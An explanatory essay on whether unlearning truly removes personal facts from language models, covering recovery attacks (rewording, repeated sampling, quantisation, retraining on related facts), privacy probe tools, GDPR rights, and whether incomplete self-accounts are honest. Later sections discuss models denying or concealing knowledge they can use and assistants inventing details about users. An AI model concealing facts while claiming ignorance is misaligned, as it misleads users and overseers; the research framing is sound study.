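Negative preference optimisation treats the text to forget as an answer that users disliked. Let r be the text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The loss function given by Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, implies that the method pushes this probability down with the following strength, where gradient ascent has a strength of 1:

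2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so the method pushes as hard as gradient ascent. With β set to 1, its strength falls to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as before. Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength, which is why it does more damage.

Refusal training fine-tunes the model to answer questions about the forget set with a phrase such as "I don't know". Representation misdirection (RMU) instead pushes the model's hidden states for text from the forget set towards a random direction, so that later layers receive little useful information. It is also designed to keep the hidden states for other text unchanged.

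If any of these methods removed the facts about the engineer, the model's account of her would resemble one from a model that was never trained on text about her. That model might deny having information about her, or guess a few details that suit her name. If the methods only suppressed the facts, refusal training would produce a polite denial, while the other methods could produce false statements or broken text.

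Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, had a small Llama model unlearn four topics, including Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. After gradient ascent with a retain set, 84 per cent of the model's answers about these topics were gibberish. After negative preference optimisation, only 25 per cent were, but one answer about Spears replaced the true event with an invented scandal. If deletion led a model to invent a scandal about the woman in Lyon, she could be worse off than before.

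A model that answers with gibberish also isn't behaving as if it had never learned the facts, since an ordinary model answers fluently about people it doesn't know. When the people are invented, researchers can train a comparison model that never learned the facts. *FAME* (2025), a benchmark about fictional actors, calls this the gold model and trains it only on the facts to keep. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measures how far the output probabilities of unlearned models are from those of a comparison model. For TOFU's invented authors, the distance was 0.7 to 1.2 after gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation. It was only about 0.1, at the same level of forgetting, after methods that try to return the model to its earlier state, for instance by subtracting the weight changes associated with the forget set.

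### Rewording the question

The simplest recovery test is to ask for the same fact in other words. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, did this with eight unlearning methods, using four-option questions on a technical subject. The original model answered 66.5 per cent correctly. After unlearning with a method called ELM, it scored about 30 per cent, little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Adding one kind of irrelevant text to the questions raised its score to 57.3 per cent, restoring more than three-quarters of its original advantage over guessing.

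None of the other seven methods showed a comparable recovery. Three of them, including RMU, left the model's general knowledge about as good as before. The other four reduced it, so they may have shown less recovery partly because the model had become worse at answering questions in general.

RMU's resistance to rewording didn't extend to other kinds of question. Peleg and colleagues collected 25 facts for each topic and wrote three types of question about each fact. For the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, a direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question gives the number of seconds and asks which shuttle it was. An indirect question asks for the number without naming the shuttle, so the model first has to work out which disaster is meant.

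Each question had 15 variants, and a fact counted as retained if the model answered any variant correctly. The table shows the percentage of Challenger facts that the Llama model retained after unlearning that used only direct questions. JensUn++ is the researchers' own method.

| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
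| Gradient ascent with retain set | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Scores on the reverse questions probably overestimate how much knowledge remains. A model that answers "Challenger" to every question about a shuttle accident would get nearly all of them right, even if it had lost every detail. The 80 per cent for RMU is more informative because the model had to produce the detail itself. However, the models had many chances to guess, and the test included no comparison model that had never read about the disaster.

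When the researchers broadened the unlearning to include reverse questions and more closely related facts to keep, the last figure fell from 96 to 12 per cent for negative preference optimisation but stayed at 100 per cent for RMU. The choice of training questions can therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

### Questions that need several steps

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods on three models with six kinds of multi-step question. Some questions link two facts. For example, a model that has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a French citizen may still be able to name the continent of his country. Others require the model to rule out alternatives or to reason backwards from something that isn't true. The researchers measured forgetting as

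forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

The results varied widely with the kind of question. On a Llama model, one method scored 63.5 per cent on questions that link two facts but 27.6 per cent on questions that require backward reasoning. Another scored minus 43.9 per cent on backward reasoning, meaning the model answered more of these questions correctly after unlearning than before. Trying to delete facts is unlikely to have improved the model's memory of them, so the scores probably partly reflect changes in how it reasons or guesses.

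Guessing is a particular problem with multi-step questions because their answers are often less specific than the deleted fact. A model that had lost Louis Joseph's nationality could still guess his continent, Europe, from his name.

### Sampling, emphasis and rounding

A fact may also reappear if the model answers the same question many times. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, compared repeated asking with a method that draws the model's attention to important words in the question. To find those words, they removed each word in turn and measured how much less likely the original model's answer became. They then repeated some of the important words at the end of the question and asked the unlearned model again.

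Across six unlearning methods, emphasis recovered an average of 51.2 per cent of the forgotten answers about BBC news articles, compared with 33.8 per cent for repeated sampling. For the Harry Potter books, the figures were 30.7 and 15.3 per cent. But to use emphasis, the researchers needed the original model to find the important words. They also tried different combinations of those words, which gave the model several chances to answer correctly.

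Emphasis didn't keep its advantage in the later benchmark by Qian and colleagues, a team with several of the same members. On single-step questions, repeated sampling recovered more than emphasis in 13 of 18 combinations of model and unlearning method, so someone checking a deletion should use both.

Qian and colleagues also tried to recover facts through quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to fewer digits. Companies commonly do this to make models cheaper to run. Unlearning often changes each weight only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities, so rounding can give the unlearned model much the same weights as a rounded copy of the original. After gradient ascent on the Llama model, rounding brought back 85.7 per cent of the forgotten answers to single-step questions. Rounding can't teach a model anything about Louis Joseph, so facts that return this way were still in the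 weights. If OpenAI tested the woman's deletion on the full model and then served a rounded copy, the result might not apply to the model people use.

Qian and colleagues recovered a larger share of multi-step answers than of single-step ones in 40 of the 54 combinations of model, unlearning method and recovery method. The share was smaller in 12 and equal in two. Many of the differences are small, and some may exist only because multi-step answers are easier to guess.

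### Why probes don't settle the matter

A company could also probe the model's hidden states for the deleted facts, but finding nothing would be weak evidence that they were removed. As with the models trained to deny a secret, a probe can miss a fact that the model isn't using at that moment. Jang and colleagues found no useful information with probes after RMU, but Deeb and Roger cite work in which carefully written prompts got models to reveal knowledge that RMU was supposed to have removed.

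### Teaching some facts again and testing others

Researchers can also briefly retrain an unlearned model. If they retrain it on the deleted facts, a correct answer afterwards shows little, because the model may have learned the facts from the new training. Earlier researchers therefore measured how quickly a model relearned, but they had no clear standard for how quick relearning had to be to suggest that the knowledge was still there.

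Deeb and Roger retrained a model on some of the deleted facts and tested it on the rest. Suppose a company makes a model unlearn the birth years of 100 invented people. A tester retrains the model on the years of 80 of them and then asks about the other 20. Because the years are random, the 80 give no information about the 20. If the model now answers correctly, the missing years were probably in the weights all along, and the retraining only undid a general tendency not to produce birth years.

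The retraining can still help the model a little in other ways, because the model may learn the format of the questions or that most of the people were born in the same few decades. The tester should therefore give the same retraining to a model that never learned any of the 100 years. Only the unlearned model's lead over this comparison model is evidence that the deleted facts remained.

The main test used four-option questions and an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters. One set of facts covered major events of the twentieth century and their dates. Deeb and Roger applied an unlearning method to all the facts in a set, then retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. For facts from pretraining, the model recovered at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining, whichever unlearning method they used. On the dates, recovery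 remained high even when RMU, one of these methods, was so strong that the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to retain fell to 25 per cent.

The 88 per cent needs adjusting, because a model that guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time. If the original model scored 68 per cent, for example, a model that guessed every answer would appear to have recovered 37 per cent of that accuracy. Even after this adjustment, most of the knowledge had come back.

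Deeb and Roger also planted random birth years by fine-tuning and then unlearned them. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but two other methods kept recovery below 35 per cent, which may be little better than guessing. Planted facts therefore seem easier to remove than facts from pretraining, at least in this dataset. Many unlearning tests use them, including those on TOFU's fictional authors, so a method that removes planted facts may fail on what a model learned about a real person from the web.

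### Retraining on unrelated people

Facts can also come back when nobody is trying to recover them. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten TOFU authors and then retrained it on harmless questions. In one version, the questions were about the same ten authors but didn't ask for their names. In the other, they asked for different authors' names, in wording similar to the deleted questions. The similarly worded questions brought back far more of the deleted names.

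The researchers traced this to the repetitive form of the answers. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the standard opening, such as "The full name of the author is", and affected the name much less. When the researchers supplied the opening, the model gave the correct name about 90 per cent of the time.

Refusal training was the most fragile approach. It suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation, but nearly all of them returned after a few steps of retraining. A developer that later fine-tuned its model on ordinary questions about other people could therefore undo a deletion by accident.

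### Methods designed to resist recovery

As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues propose wording the deletion questions in many different ways, so that suppressing one standard phrase isn't enough to satisfy the training. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on these varied questions, the names didn't return, even when the researchers retrained the model on similarly worded questions. The method also did less damage to the model's knowledge of other authors, perhaps because it needed fewer steps.

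Xiao and colleagues changed which parts of the hidden states unlearning affects. Hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. The directions with the most variation tend to reflect patterns that many texts share, and ordinary unlearning acts mostly on these. Retraining on similar text then reverses the change. For a direction k with variance σ_k², they estimate the share that retraining reverses as

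share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−c × σ_k² × T)

where T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 95 per cent of the change in one direction, it will reverse only about 3 per cent in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The researchers' method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore ignores the high-variance directions when it calculates what to change. They combined it with an existing technique called CIR, which removes shared patterns from the weight updates.

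They repeated Deeb and Roger's retraining test on the dates of twentieth-century events. The table shows accuracy on the dates left out of retraining and on a separate test of general knowledge. MLP Breaking, another unlearning method, disrupts the outputs of components thought to store facts.

| Method | Dates before retraining | Dates after retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4% | not tested | 65.1% |
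| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 30.8% | 54.9% | 52.0% |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

After plain RMU, retraining restored about 90 per cent of the original model's advantage over guessing. The combination in the last row reduced this to about 14 per cent, with little loss of general knowledge. Most of the improvement over plain RMU came from CIR, and MCU contributed less.

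The results may still overstate how much knowledge these methods remove. Deeb and Roger warn that their test could fail if a model hides each fact separately, because recovering some facts would then not help recover the others. MCU might cause this, since it steers its changes towards directions specific to individual texts. Xiao and colleagues also focused on retraining and left prompt attacks for future work.

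Peleg and colleagues' method, JensUn++, combines refusal training with varied questions. It teaches the model to switch to a refusal even after it has begun to give the deleted answer. After the Llama model had unlearned all four topics one after another, it still knew 3 per cent of the facts by the strictest count, compared with 95 per cent before. Questions in other languages and role-playing prompts recovered no more. The remaining facts were all about Spears's conservatorship, the last topic it unlearned.

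The researchers also retrained the models after unlearning, but only on facts the models were meant to keep. JensUn++ again left the least recoverable knowledge. Retraining on some of the unlearned facts would be a more demanding test, and especially useful here because Yoon and colleagues found refusal training easy to reverse. JensUn++ may do better than the refusal methods Yoon and colleagues tested because it trains on varied questions.

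### Is the model only guessing?

A defender of unlearning could reply that a recovered answer doesn't prove that the fact survived, because the model may have inferred it from related facts that weren't targeted for removal. For example, a model that has lost the date of a battle may still know when the war took place, which could let it rule out three of the four options in a multiple-choice question.

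Deeb and Roger tested this with the random birth years, which no model can infer. A model that had never learned them scored at most 31.2 per cent after the usual retraining, only about 6 points above chance. To build a model in which they knew the years were hidden, they trained only the first half of its layers on the years, until it got 98 per cent right, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the years it was supposed to forget fell to 35 per cent. After retraining on some of these, it rose to 83 per cent on the others. Inference can't explain the gap between 83 and 31 per cent, so the test does detect hidden facts.

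The names that Yoon and colleagues recovered are also hard to explain by guessing. The model got credit only for an author's exact full name, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model might guess "Al-Kuwaiti" from a birthplace in Kuwait, but it is unlikely to guess the full name.

For historical dates, no one has a comparison model trained on everything except those dates. The models that Xiao and colleagues made resistant to recovery are a partial substitute. The best of them kept nearly all its general knowledge, but after the same retraining it scored only 30.9 per cent on the dates, compared with 64.3 per cent for the plain RMU model. If general knowledge and retraining were enough to work out the answers, both models should have done well. The comparison is imperfect because the more resistant method may also have damaged related historical knowledge that the RMU model could still use.

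The objection is stronger against tests that rely on prompts. Zhang and colleagues, Qian and colleagues, and Peleg and colleagues all count correct answers without subtracting the number a model would get right if it had never learned the facts. Their recovery rates are best read as upper estimates of how much knowledge their questions brought back, although other questions might bring back more.

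### What "I have no information about this person" is worth

For a model that has been through unlearning, the sentence is very weak evidence of removal. In the Challenger test of RMU, direct and indirect questions together retrieved 20 of the 25 facts, but direct questions retrieved only one. If those 20 facts are typical, a suppressed fact fails to appear under direct questioning 95 per cent of the time. Someone who began by thinking removal and suppression equally likely should, after such a silence, raise the probability of removal only from 50 to about 51 per cent:

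1 / (1 + 0.95) = 0.51

The calculation assumes that a removed fact never appears, and it applies to one method and one topic. A better method would make removal more likely from the start, but the evidence for that would come from the method's recovery tests, not the model's reply.

The wording of the reply doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone either. For JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues took the refusal from the original model's replies to questions about things that don't exist. A successful refusal will therefore sound just like the reply of a model that doesn't know the answer.

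The woman in Lyon can still run her own checks by rewording her questions, repeating them, and asking about her street or running club without giving her name. If the model gives her exact running time but doesn't give equally confident times for invented runners, she has good reason to think the deletion failed. If she gets nothing back, she has learned much less, because she can't retrain the model or examine a compressed copy.

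OpenAI could give her better evidence by including invented people in the pretraining text, unlearning them together with her, and retraining a copy of the model on some of the facts about them to see whether the others return. Giving the same retraining to a second model that had never read about these people would show how much of any recovery was guesswork. The company would need to repeat the test whenever it compressed or fine-tuned the model, since either step can bring deleted facts back.

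Suppression still stops a stranger from getting her address by simply asking for it, which may be the main concern for many people. The protection is much weaker for a model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can retrain it. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models has a similar problem. Yoon and colleagues point out that such a company could block training data about the deleted person, but would find it hard to spot harmless questions about other people that have the same form.

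## Can people find out what a model associates with their name?

The woman in Lyon can try to check what ChatGPT's model holds about her by questioning it in a chat window, comparing its answers with what she remembers, and using her legal right to ask OpenAI what data it processes about her.

Private people are the hardest case because the training text rarely mentions them, other people share their names, and models decline questions about them. They can usually check a model's account only against what they remember about themselves.

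### Completing a sentence instead of writing a list

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) introduces LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), a browser tool that lets people test a model themselves. A user enters her full name, picks three of 50 features, such as eye colour or employer, and types in the true answers. The tool then has the model complete sentences about her, so the test doesn't depend on what the model would include in a list or where the list would end.

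LMP2 adapts WikiMem, an earlier method for open models that tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to "Harry Potter's residence is Hogwarts" than to the same sentence with "Spain". Commercial chat services don't let outsiders get the probability of a sentence they choose, so LMP2 sends "Harry Potter's residence is Ho" and tells the model to output only the corrected last word. It does this with five wordings and repeats each one with 20 random pairs of letters, such as "Po", in place of "Ho". A feature with one true answer therefore takes 5 × (1 + 20) = 105 requests.

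The tool calculates two numbers from the replies:

- Association strength combines how often the model gives a value with the average probability of that value, and frequency counts for more. The tool scales the results so that the strengths of the leading values add up to 100 per cent.
- Confidence measures how far that strength is concentrated on a single value. If it is below 15 per cent, the user sees a message that there are no meaningful associations.

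Some answers are likely for anybody, so the tool also runs the sentences with "This person" instead of the name and adjusts for the result.

LMP2 can bring out a fact that the model would leave out of a list, as a direct question can. But the user has to supply the answer, as with a probe, so LMP2 can't reveal a fact she has forgotten.

### Famous names and invented ones

Staufer and Morehouse first tried the method on 100 famous people and 100 invented names. They tested three small open models (Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B) and five commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3 and Cohere Command A). Confidence was higher for the famous people, though the difference was small for Gemini and Llama. On a measure that combines coverage and precision, Grok-3 scored 0.54 for the famous people, GPT-5 scored 0.47, and Ministral scored lowest, at 0.16.

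GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave famous people's full dates of birth with a precision of at least 0.83. A random guess would be right less than once in 35,000 attempts. The first two digits in the prompt might improve those odds to about one in a thousand, but that is still far too low to explain the result, so the models must have learned most of these dates.

High-confidence answers were sometimes wrong. Many models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1", the North American dialling code, for a phone number.

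### What GPT-4o got right about ordinary people

The user studies had 458 participants, all living in the EU. Of these, 155 only answered a survey, in which 60 per cent said they would like to use such a tool. The other 303 tried LMP2 with GPT-4o, now an old model, and rated 45 per cent of its top guesses as correct.

GPT-4o reached at least 60 per cent accuracy on 11 of the 50 features. Four of those results come from only 3 to 14 people each. One is the number of people the participant has killed, which the model got right for seven of eight people, presumably by answering zero. The table shows some of the features that more people chose, with medical conditions for comparison.

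| Feature | People who chose it | Correct | Available online, according to participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% | 58% |
| Academic degree | 23 | 17% | 87% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% | 33% |

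The model did best on features that a stranger could often guess from a person's name or from what is common. It did badly on jobs and degrees, even though most participants said these were online. The tool handles multi-word answers poorly, which may have lowered those two scores. But the model also got only 2 of about 45 dates of birth right, although it had done very well on those of famous people.

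### Memory or a good guess?

If GPT-4o answers that a woman called Marie Martin speaks French, the answer may come from training text about her, or only from her French name. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, list four possible sources of a correct answer: a memorised record, clues in the prompt, a combination of indirect details from the training text, and what is common in the population. They conclude that the output alone can't show which of these produced it.

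The results suggest that the model inferred much of what it got right from the name itself. Accuracy was 50.3 per cent among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4 per cent among those who thought it didn't. Accuracy was similar for rare names (45.6 per cent) and common ones (50.0 per cent). If the model had relied mainly on memory, it should have been more accurate for rare names, because fewer people share them.

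Two other results seem to be evidence of memory rather than guessing. The model's accuracy was 60.8 per cent for features that participants had seen or put online, and 32.2 per cent for the rest. However, what people put online, such as their gender, is also often easy to guess. The model also did well on less common traits, such as blue eyes. Staufer and Morehouse argue that a model that only gave the most common answer would answer "brown" for everyone.

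The design of the prompts may also explain the blue eyes. A participant with blue eyes typed "blue" into the tool, so some of the prompts about her ended in "bl". The random pairs of letters always contained at least one vowel, so "bl", "br" and "gr" could only have come from a participant's true answer. In five of the 105 requests, the model was therefore completing a word whose first two letters practically gave away the colour. The comparison with "This person" should cancel some of this advantage, but it's unclear how much. The random letters may not offset it either. In a test on famous people, raising the number of random pairs from none to 50 changed the share of facts that counted as memorised by only about one percentage point.

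The hints may also explain part of the difference in confidence between famous and invented people. Invented people have no true residence or employer, so the prompts about them presumably contained only random letters.

### A control that separates the two

An invented name can still be a good control if it closely resembles the real one and comes with the same hints. For each participant, researchers could make up a person whose name suggests the same gender and origin, and run the tool on that name with the participant's own answers. Any success with the invented name must come from guessing or from the hints, so

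evidence of memory = accuracy for real names − accuracy for matched invented names

If the tool gave the right native language for 77 per cent of participants and "succeeded" for 74 per cent of their invented counterparts, only 3 percentage points could be attributed to memory. For dates of birth, even a low score could be good evidence of memory if the score for invented names were close to zero.

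The original WikiMem method does something similar by comparing the real name with a slightly altered one, such as "Herry Patter", as well as with "This person". LMP2 kept only the comparison with "This person", which corrects for what is common among people in general but not for what a French name suggests.

A user could also do a simple check by giving the tool a false hint. If it answers "blue" when she types "blue" and "brown" when she types "brown", it is following her input.

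Neither control can show which Marie Martin the model learned about. Adding her city or job to the prompt would narrow this down, but Staufer and colleagues warn that these details can also steer a model towards stereotypes. The strictest test would compare the model with a copy trained without text about her, but only the developer could run that test.

Staufer and Morehouse point out that the source of a claim may not matter much to the person it describes. A model that keeps attaching a criminal conviction to her name can harm her whether it memorised the claim or made it up. But the source matters for the remedy, because trying to make a model unlearn a fact it never stored can damage its other knowledge.

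### People tested the harmless facts

Of the 303 participants, 72 per cent said they would want popular language models to erase or correct personal data the models generate about them. Yet participants considered only 4 per cent of the tool's outputs a violation of their privacy, and 87 per cent no violation at all.

The difference in what they tested helps reconcile the two answers. In the survey, people were most worried about a model producing their phone number, residence or medical condition. With the tool, only 4 of the 303 people chose to test their phone number and 9 a medical condition, and GPT-4o got none of these right. The study therefore provides very little evidence about the facts that worried people most. People may have had good reason to avoid testing them, since the tool sends the user's name and the beginning of each true answer to the company that runs the model.

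The participants were also mostly young and male, and the prompts were all in English. The tool used OpenAI's developer interface, which has fewer safety filters than ChatGPT, so the same question might produce a refusal in ChatGPT.

### Assistants that fill in the rest

Many chatbots now remember details about their users between conversations. When such a chatbot describes what it knows about a user, it may combine what is in its weights with what the user said earlier and what it guessed from that. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured this guessing in *The Personalization Mirage*, using 150 invented users. They gave each model three facts about a user, for example that she is a software engineer, went climbing and has a cat. The model then did six tasks, such as choosing a birthday present for her, writing her a letter of recommendation or describing her flat.

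Claude Opus 4.7 judged 143,616 claims that 12 other models made about these users. It counted a claim as going beyond what the user had said if the claim rested on a stereotype or on nothing, even if it matched the user's hidden profile. The share of such claims ranged from 35 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49 per cent for Qwen3-8B. A human checker agreed with 95 per cent of a sample of these judgements.

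The tasks explain some of this, since describing a stranger's flat requires inventing details. The share was 58 per cent for the task about flats and 27 per cent for the one about presents.

The models also checked their own replies. Qwen3-8B flagged 13 per cent of its claims as going too far, the lowest share of any model, though the judge found that it had the highest. Kimi-K2.5 flagged 58 per cent of its claims, while the judge put the share at 43 per cent. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.60, so models that flagged a smaller share of their claims tended to have a larger share that went too far, according to the judge. With so few models, the uncertainty range runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. The differences may mostly reflect how strictly each model labels its own claims. The self-check was more useful for comparing replies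 from the same model, because the replies in which it flagged more claims tended to be the ones that the judge also marked down.

When Sun and colleagues directly asked the models to list what they could infer about a user and give the evidence, the judge found only 0.7 to 4.6 per cent of the inferences incorrect. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because a statement labelled as an inference is a weaker claim than one presented as fact. Still, someone who asks an assistant what it knows about her may get a short, careful list, while the same assistant freely makes up details when it writes a letter on her behalf.

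An assistant can also accumulate guesses about a user in its memory. In a small trial with two invented users, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first conversation and 125 after the eighth. The models were instructed to keep earlier attributes, which encouraged this growth. Users can usually view and delete such memories, but deleting them doesn't change what the model learned in training.

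### Does the law reach the weights?

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to access their personal data, and Article 17 gives them the right to have it erased in certain cases. The regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Whether these rights apply to a model depends on whether the model contains such information.

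Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to have the GDPR applied consistently across Europe, to address this. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that personal data from the training text can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A company can call its model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract data about the people in the training text, and very unlikely that queries could produce such data, even unintentionally. Regulators must decide case by case, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

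A model isn't anonymous just because it refuses to answer in a chat. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, a guide from the French regulator CNIL, says that the test for anonymity includes attacks on the model's weights as well as questions put to the model.

The EDPB also mentions inaccurate personal data that a model infers statistically, so a wrong guess can fall under the law too. How far this goes is still debated. According to Jansen, whether an invented statement about a real person counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional.

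Staufer and Morehouse instead propose giving people a limited right to have a model's consistent inferences about them corrected or erased, but a right of access only to data that the company collected from them or from other sources. This rule would be hard to apply because, as they also find, a model's outputs don't show whether it memorised a fact or inferred it.

### What a company can answer

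The CNIL has published the most detailed advice on how to reply to an access request. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) treats the training data and the model separately. For a generative model, it recommends that the developer question the model with carefully selected prompts, based on information from the person who made the request. The reply then depends on the result:

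- If the developer confirms that the model memorised her data, it must tell her so. If she asked for a copy of her data, it should also send her what it found, with examples of the outputs.
- If the developer can neither confirm memorisation nor rule it out, it should tell her that the model may have memorised data about her.
- If it still has the training data, it should confirm that it used her data for training and that the model may have stored it.

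A company can therefore include a model's outputs in its reply to an access request, but as the results of the company's own investigation. No authority seems to have accepted a model's own account as a complete answer. The CNIL's reasoning also counts against doing so, because it holds that companies generally can't yet identify everything a model has memorised about one person, and that an output may be a hallucination or come from a web search.

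The CNIL's procedure has the same weakness as OpenAI's deletion form, because the person has to know roughly what she is looking for. The CNIL lets a developer ask her for the prompts that she believes reveal her data. The developer may also show that it can't identify her in the model, in which case she can supply more details to help.

Her right of access to the training data could be more useful. If OpenAI found the club newsletter and the planning notice among its training texts and sent her copies, she would have a reference set that doesn't depend on her memory or the model's. It would include facts the model never learned, but she could test the model on each one. The CNIL acknowledges that very large collections of web text are hard to search, and suggests that a developer could ask the person making the request for the addresses of the relevant pages. If OpenAI did so, she would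 again need to know where she is mentioned.

There is little public evidence of how companies respond in practice. The clearest example is still the Austrian complaint about a wrong birthday, where OpenAI reportedly disclosed none of the man's data.

The best-known complaint since then is about accuracy rather than access. In March 2025, noyb (2025) complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of the man ChatGPT falsely described as a child murderer. According to Euronews (2025), the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children. noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission took over as lead authority, and the case was still pending 20 months after the complaint.

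Recent publications from Ireland's Data Protection Commission focus on other questions. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which covers five years of supervising AI, has sections on transparency and the right to object but none on access. *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, announces that several companies have agreed not to train models on private messages. It reminds people that they can opt out of having their data used for training, but gives no advice on finding out what a model has already learned.

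### Erasure may mean a filter

The right to erasure doesn't guarantee that facts about a person will be removed from a model's weights. The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy, but accepts that it can be disproportionately expensive. In that case, a company may filter the system's outputs if it can show that the filter works and that people can't get around it. So the woman in Lyon could receive a lawful answer to her request while her address remains in the model's weights.

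The outcome also depends on who is asking and what the data reveals. In one of the CNIL's examples, a developer may in principle refuse to erase a public figure's data from a language model that correctly describes their role. In another, a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of someone's claim, and the developer must propose a solution.

A filter that blocks a list of names can create a privacy problem, because unusual outputs for one name could show that the person has objected. For this reason, the CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data.

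The rules may change. noyb's *AI* (2026) reports on a leaked proposal from the Irish Presidency of the EU Council that, according to noyb, would put AI companies' commercial interests ahead of people's fundamental rights.

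## What does an incomplete account say about a model's honesty?

Suppose a chatbot gives the woman in Lyon six facts about herself and adds, "That is all I know." She then asks who won a local race, and it correctly names her. She may well feel that it lied. Whether it did depends on what counts as a lie and on why her win was missing from the list.

### Omission, denial and the claim to be complete

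Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, give a common definition: a model is honest if it accurately reports its beliefs and how confident it is in them. For accounts, a narrower definition is easier to apply. A model is honest if it doesn't assert anything that conflicts with its own information. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests probes as detectors of deception, uses a version of this. A reply contains a knowing falsehood if it includes a statement s for which

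Bel_M(not s | C)

meaning that the model M, given the preceding conversation C, believes that s is false. Misleading statements that are true don't count.

An account that gives the harbour engineer's job but leaves out her birthplace contains no false statement, so by this definition it is incomplete but honest. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) defines lying more broadly, so that deliberately leaving out key information also counts. The paper treats omission and outright falsehood as opposite directions in a model's internal states, and reports that the model's replies could be steered towards either.

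Saying "I don't know where she was born" differs from leaving out her birthplace because it makes a claim about what the model knows. If the model answers "Porto" when asked another way, it denied having a fact it could use. If the weights encode the birthplace but no question retrieves it, the denial is a fair description of what the model can do.

"That is all I know" is a claim about the model's memory. It conflicts with the model's information only if the model has some indication that more facts remain. A model that stops because its list has reached the usual length has no such indication, so its claim is unfounded but not a knowing falsehood. The claim still fails the broader definition of honesty because it overstates the model's confidence. "That is all I can recall right now" would be accurate in both cases.

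*Telling FIBS* acknowledges that it is hard to establish what a model believes. It is easier when the conversation contains the evidence, such as the output of a tool the model has just used. There is no such evidence for a fact in the weights, so when the model's account omits one, a checker has to work out why.

### Why a fact goes missing

An account may omit a fact that the weights encode because the model failed to retrieve it, or because the model could have retrieved it but didn't know it had the fact. Training may also have taught the model to be brief or cautious about certain kinds of detail. Or the model may be concealing the fact, which here means that it can use the fact but has learned to deny it. These explanations lead to different predictions.

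| Explanation | Do cues close the gap? | Is the gap limited to certain topics? | Does the model use the fact while denying it? | Does the fact show in its internal states? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed retrieval | Often, if they resemble the original text or prompt more reasoning | No, but rare facts suffer most | No | Only once a cue works |
| Ignorance of its own knowledge | Yes, a direct question is enough | No | Sometimes, in no clear pattern | Not when the list ends, but yes under a direct question |
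| Learned brevity | Yes, a request for more is enough | No | No | Possibly, as one of several things it could add |
| Learned caution | Only if the request seems harmless | Yes, to sensitive details about anyone | Sometimes | Not necessarily, since it may refuse without recalling the fact |
| Concealment | Direct questions fail, but indirect tasks may work | Yes, to whatever it conceals | Yes | More often during a denial than during an ordinary omission |

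To distinguish brevity from ignorance, a checker can ask for a much longer list. A model that was only being brief should add true facts, while one that can't tell what it knows will probably add invented ones too. Caution and concealment can both produce a refusal, and whether the refusal is honest depends on its wording. "I can't share private details about individuals" is an honest reply. If the model could use information about a woman, replying "I have no information about her" is dishonest, even if its developer wanted to protect her privacy.

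The last column is the hardest to apply. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) show strong signals for "female" in a model's hidden states while the model denies knowing the user's gender. But they chose the clearest examples, and their models that refused to reveal a secret word often showed no trace of it.

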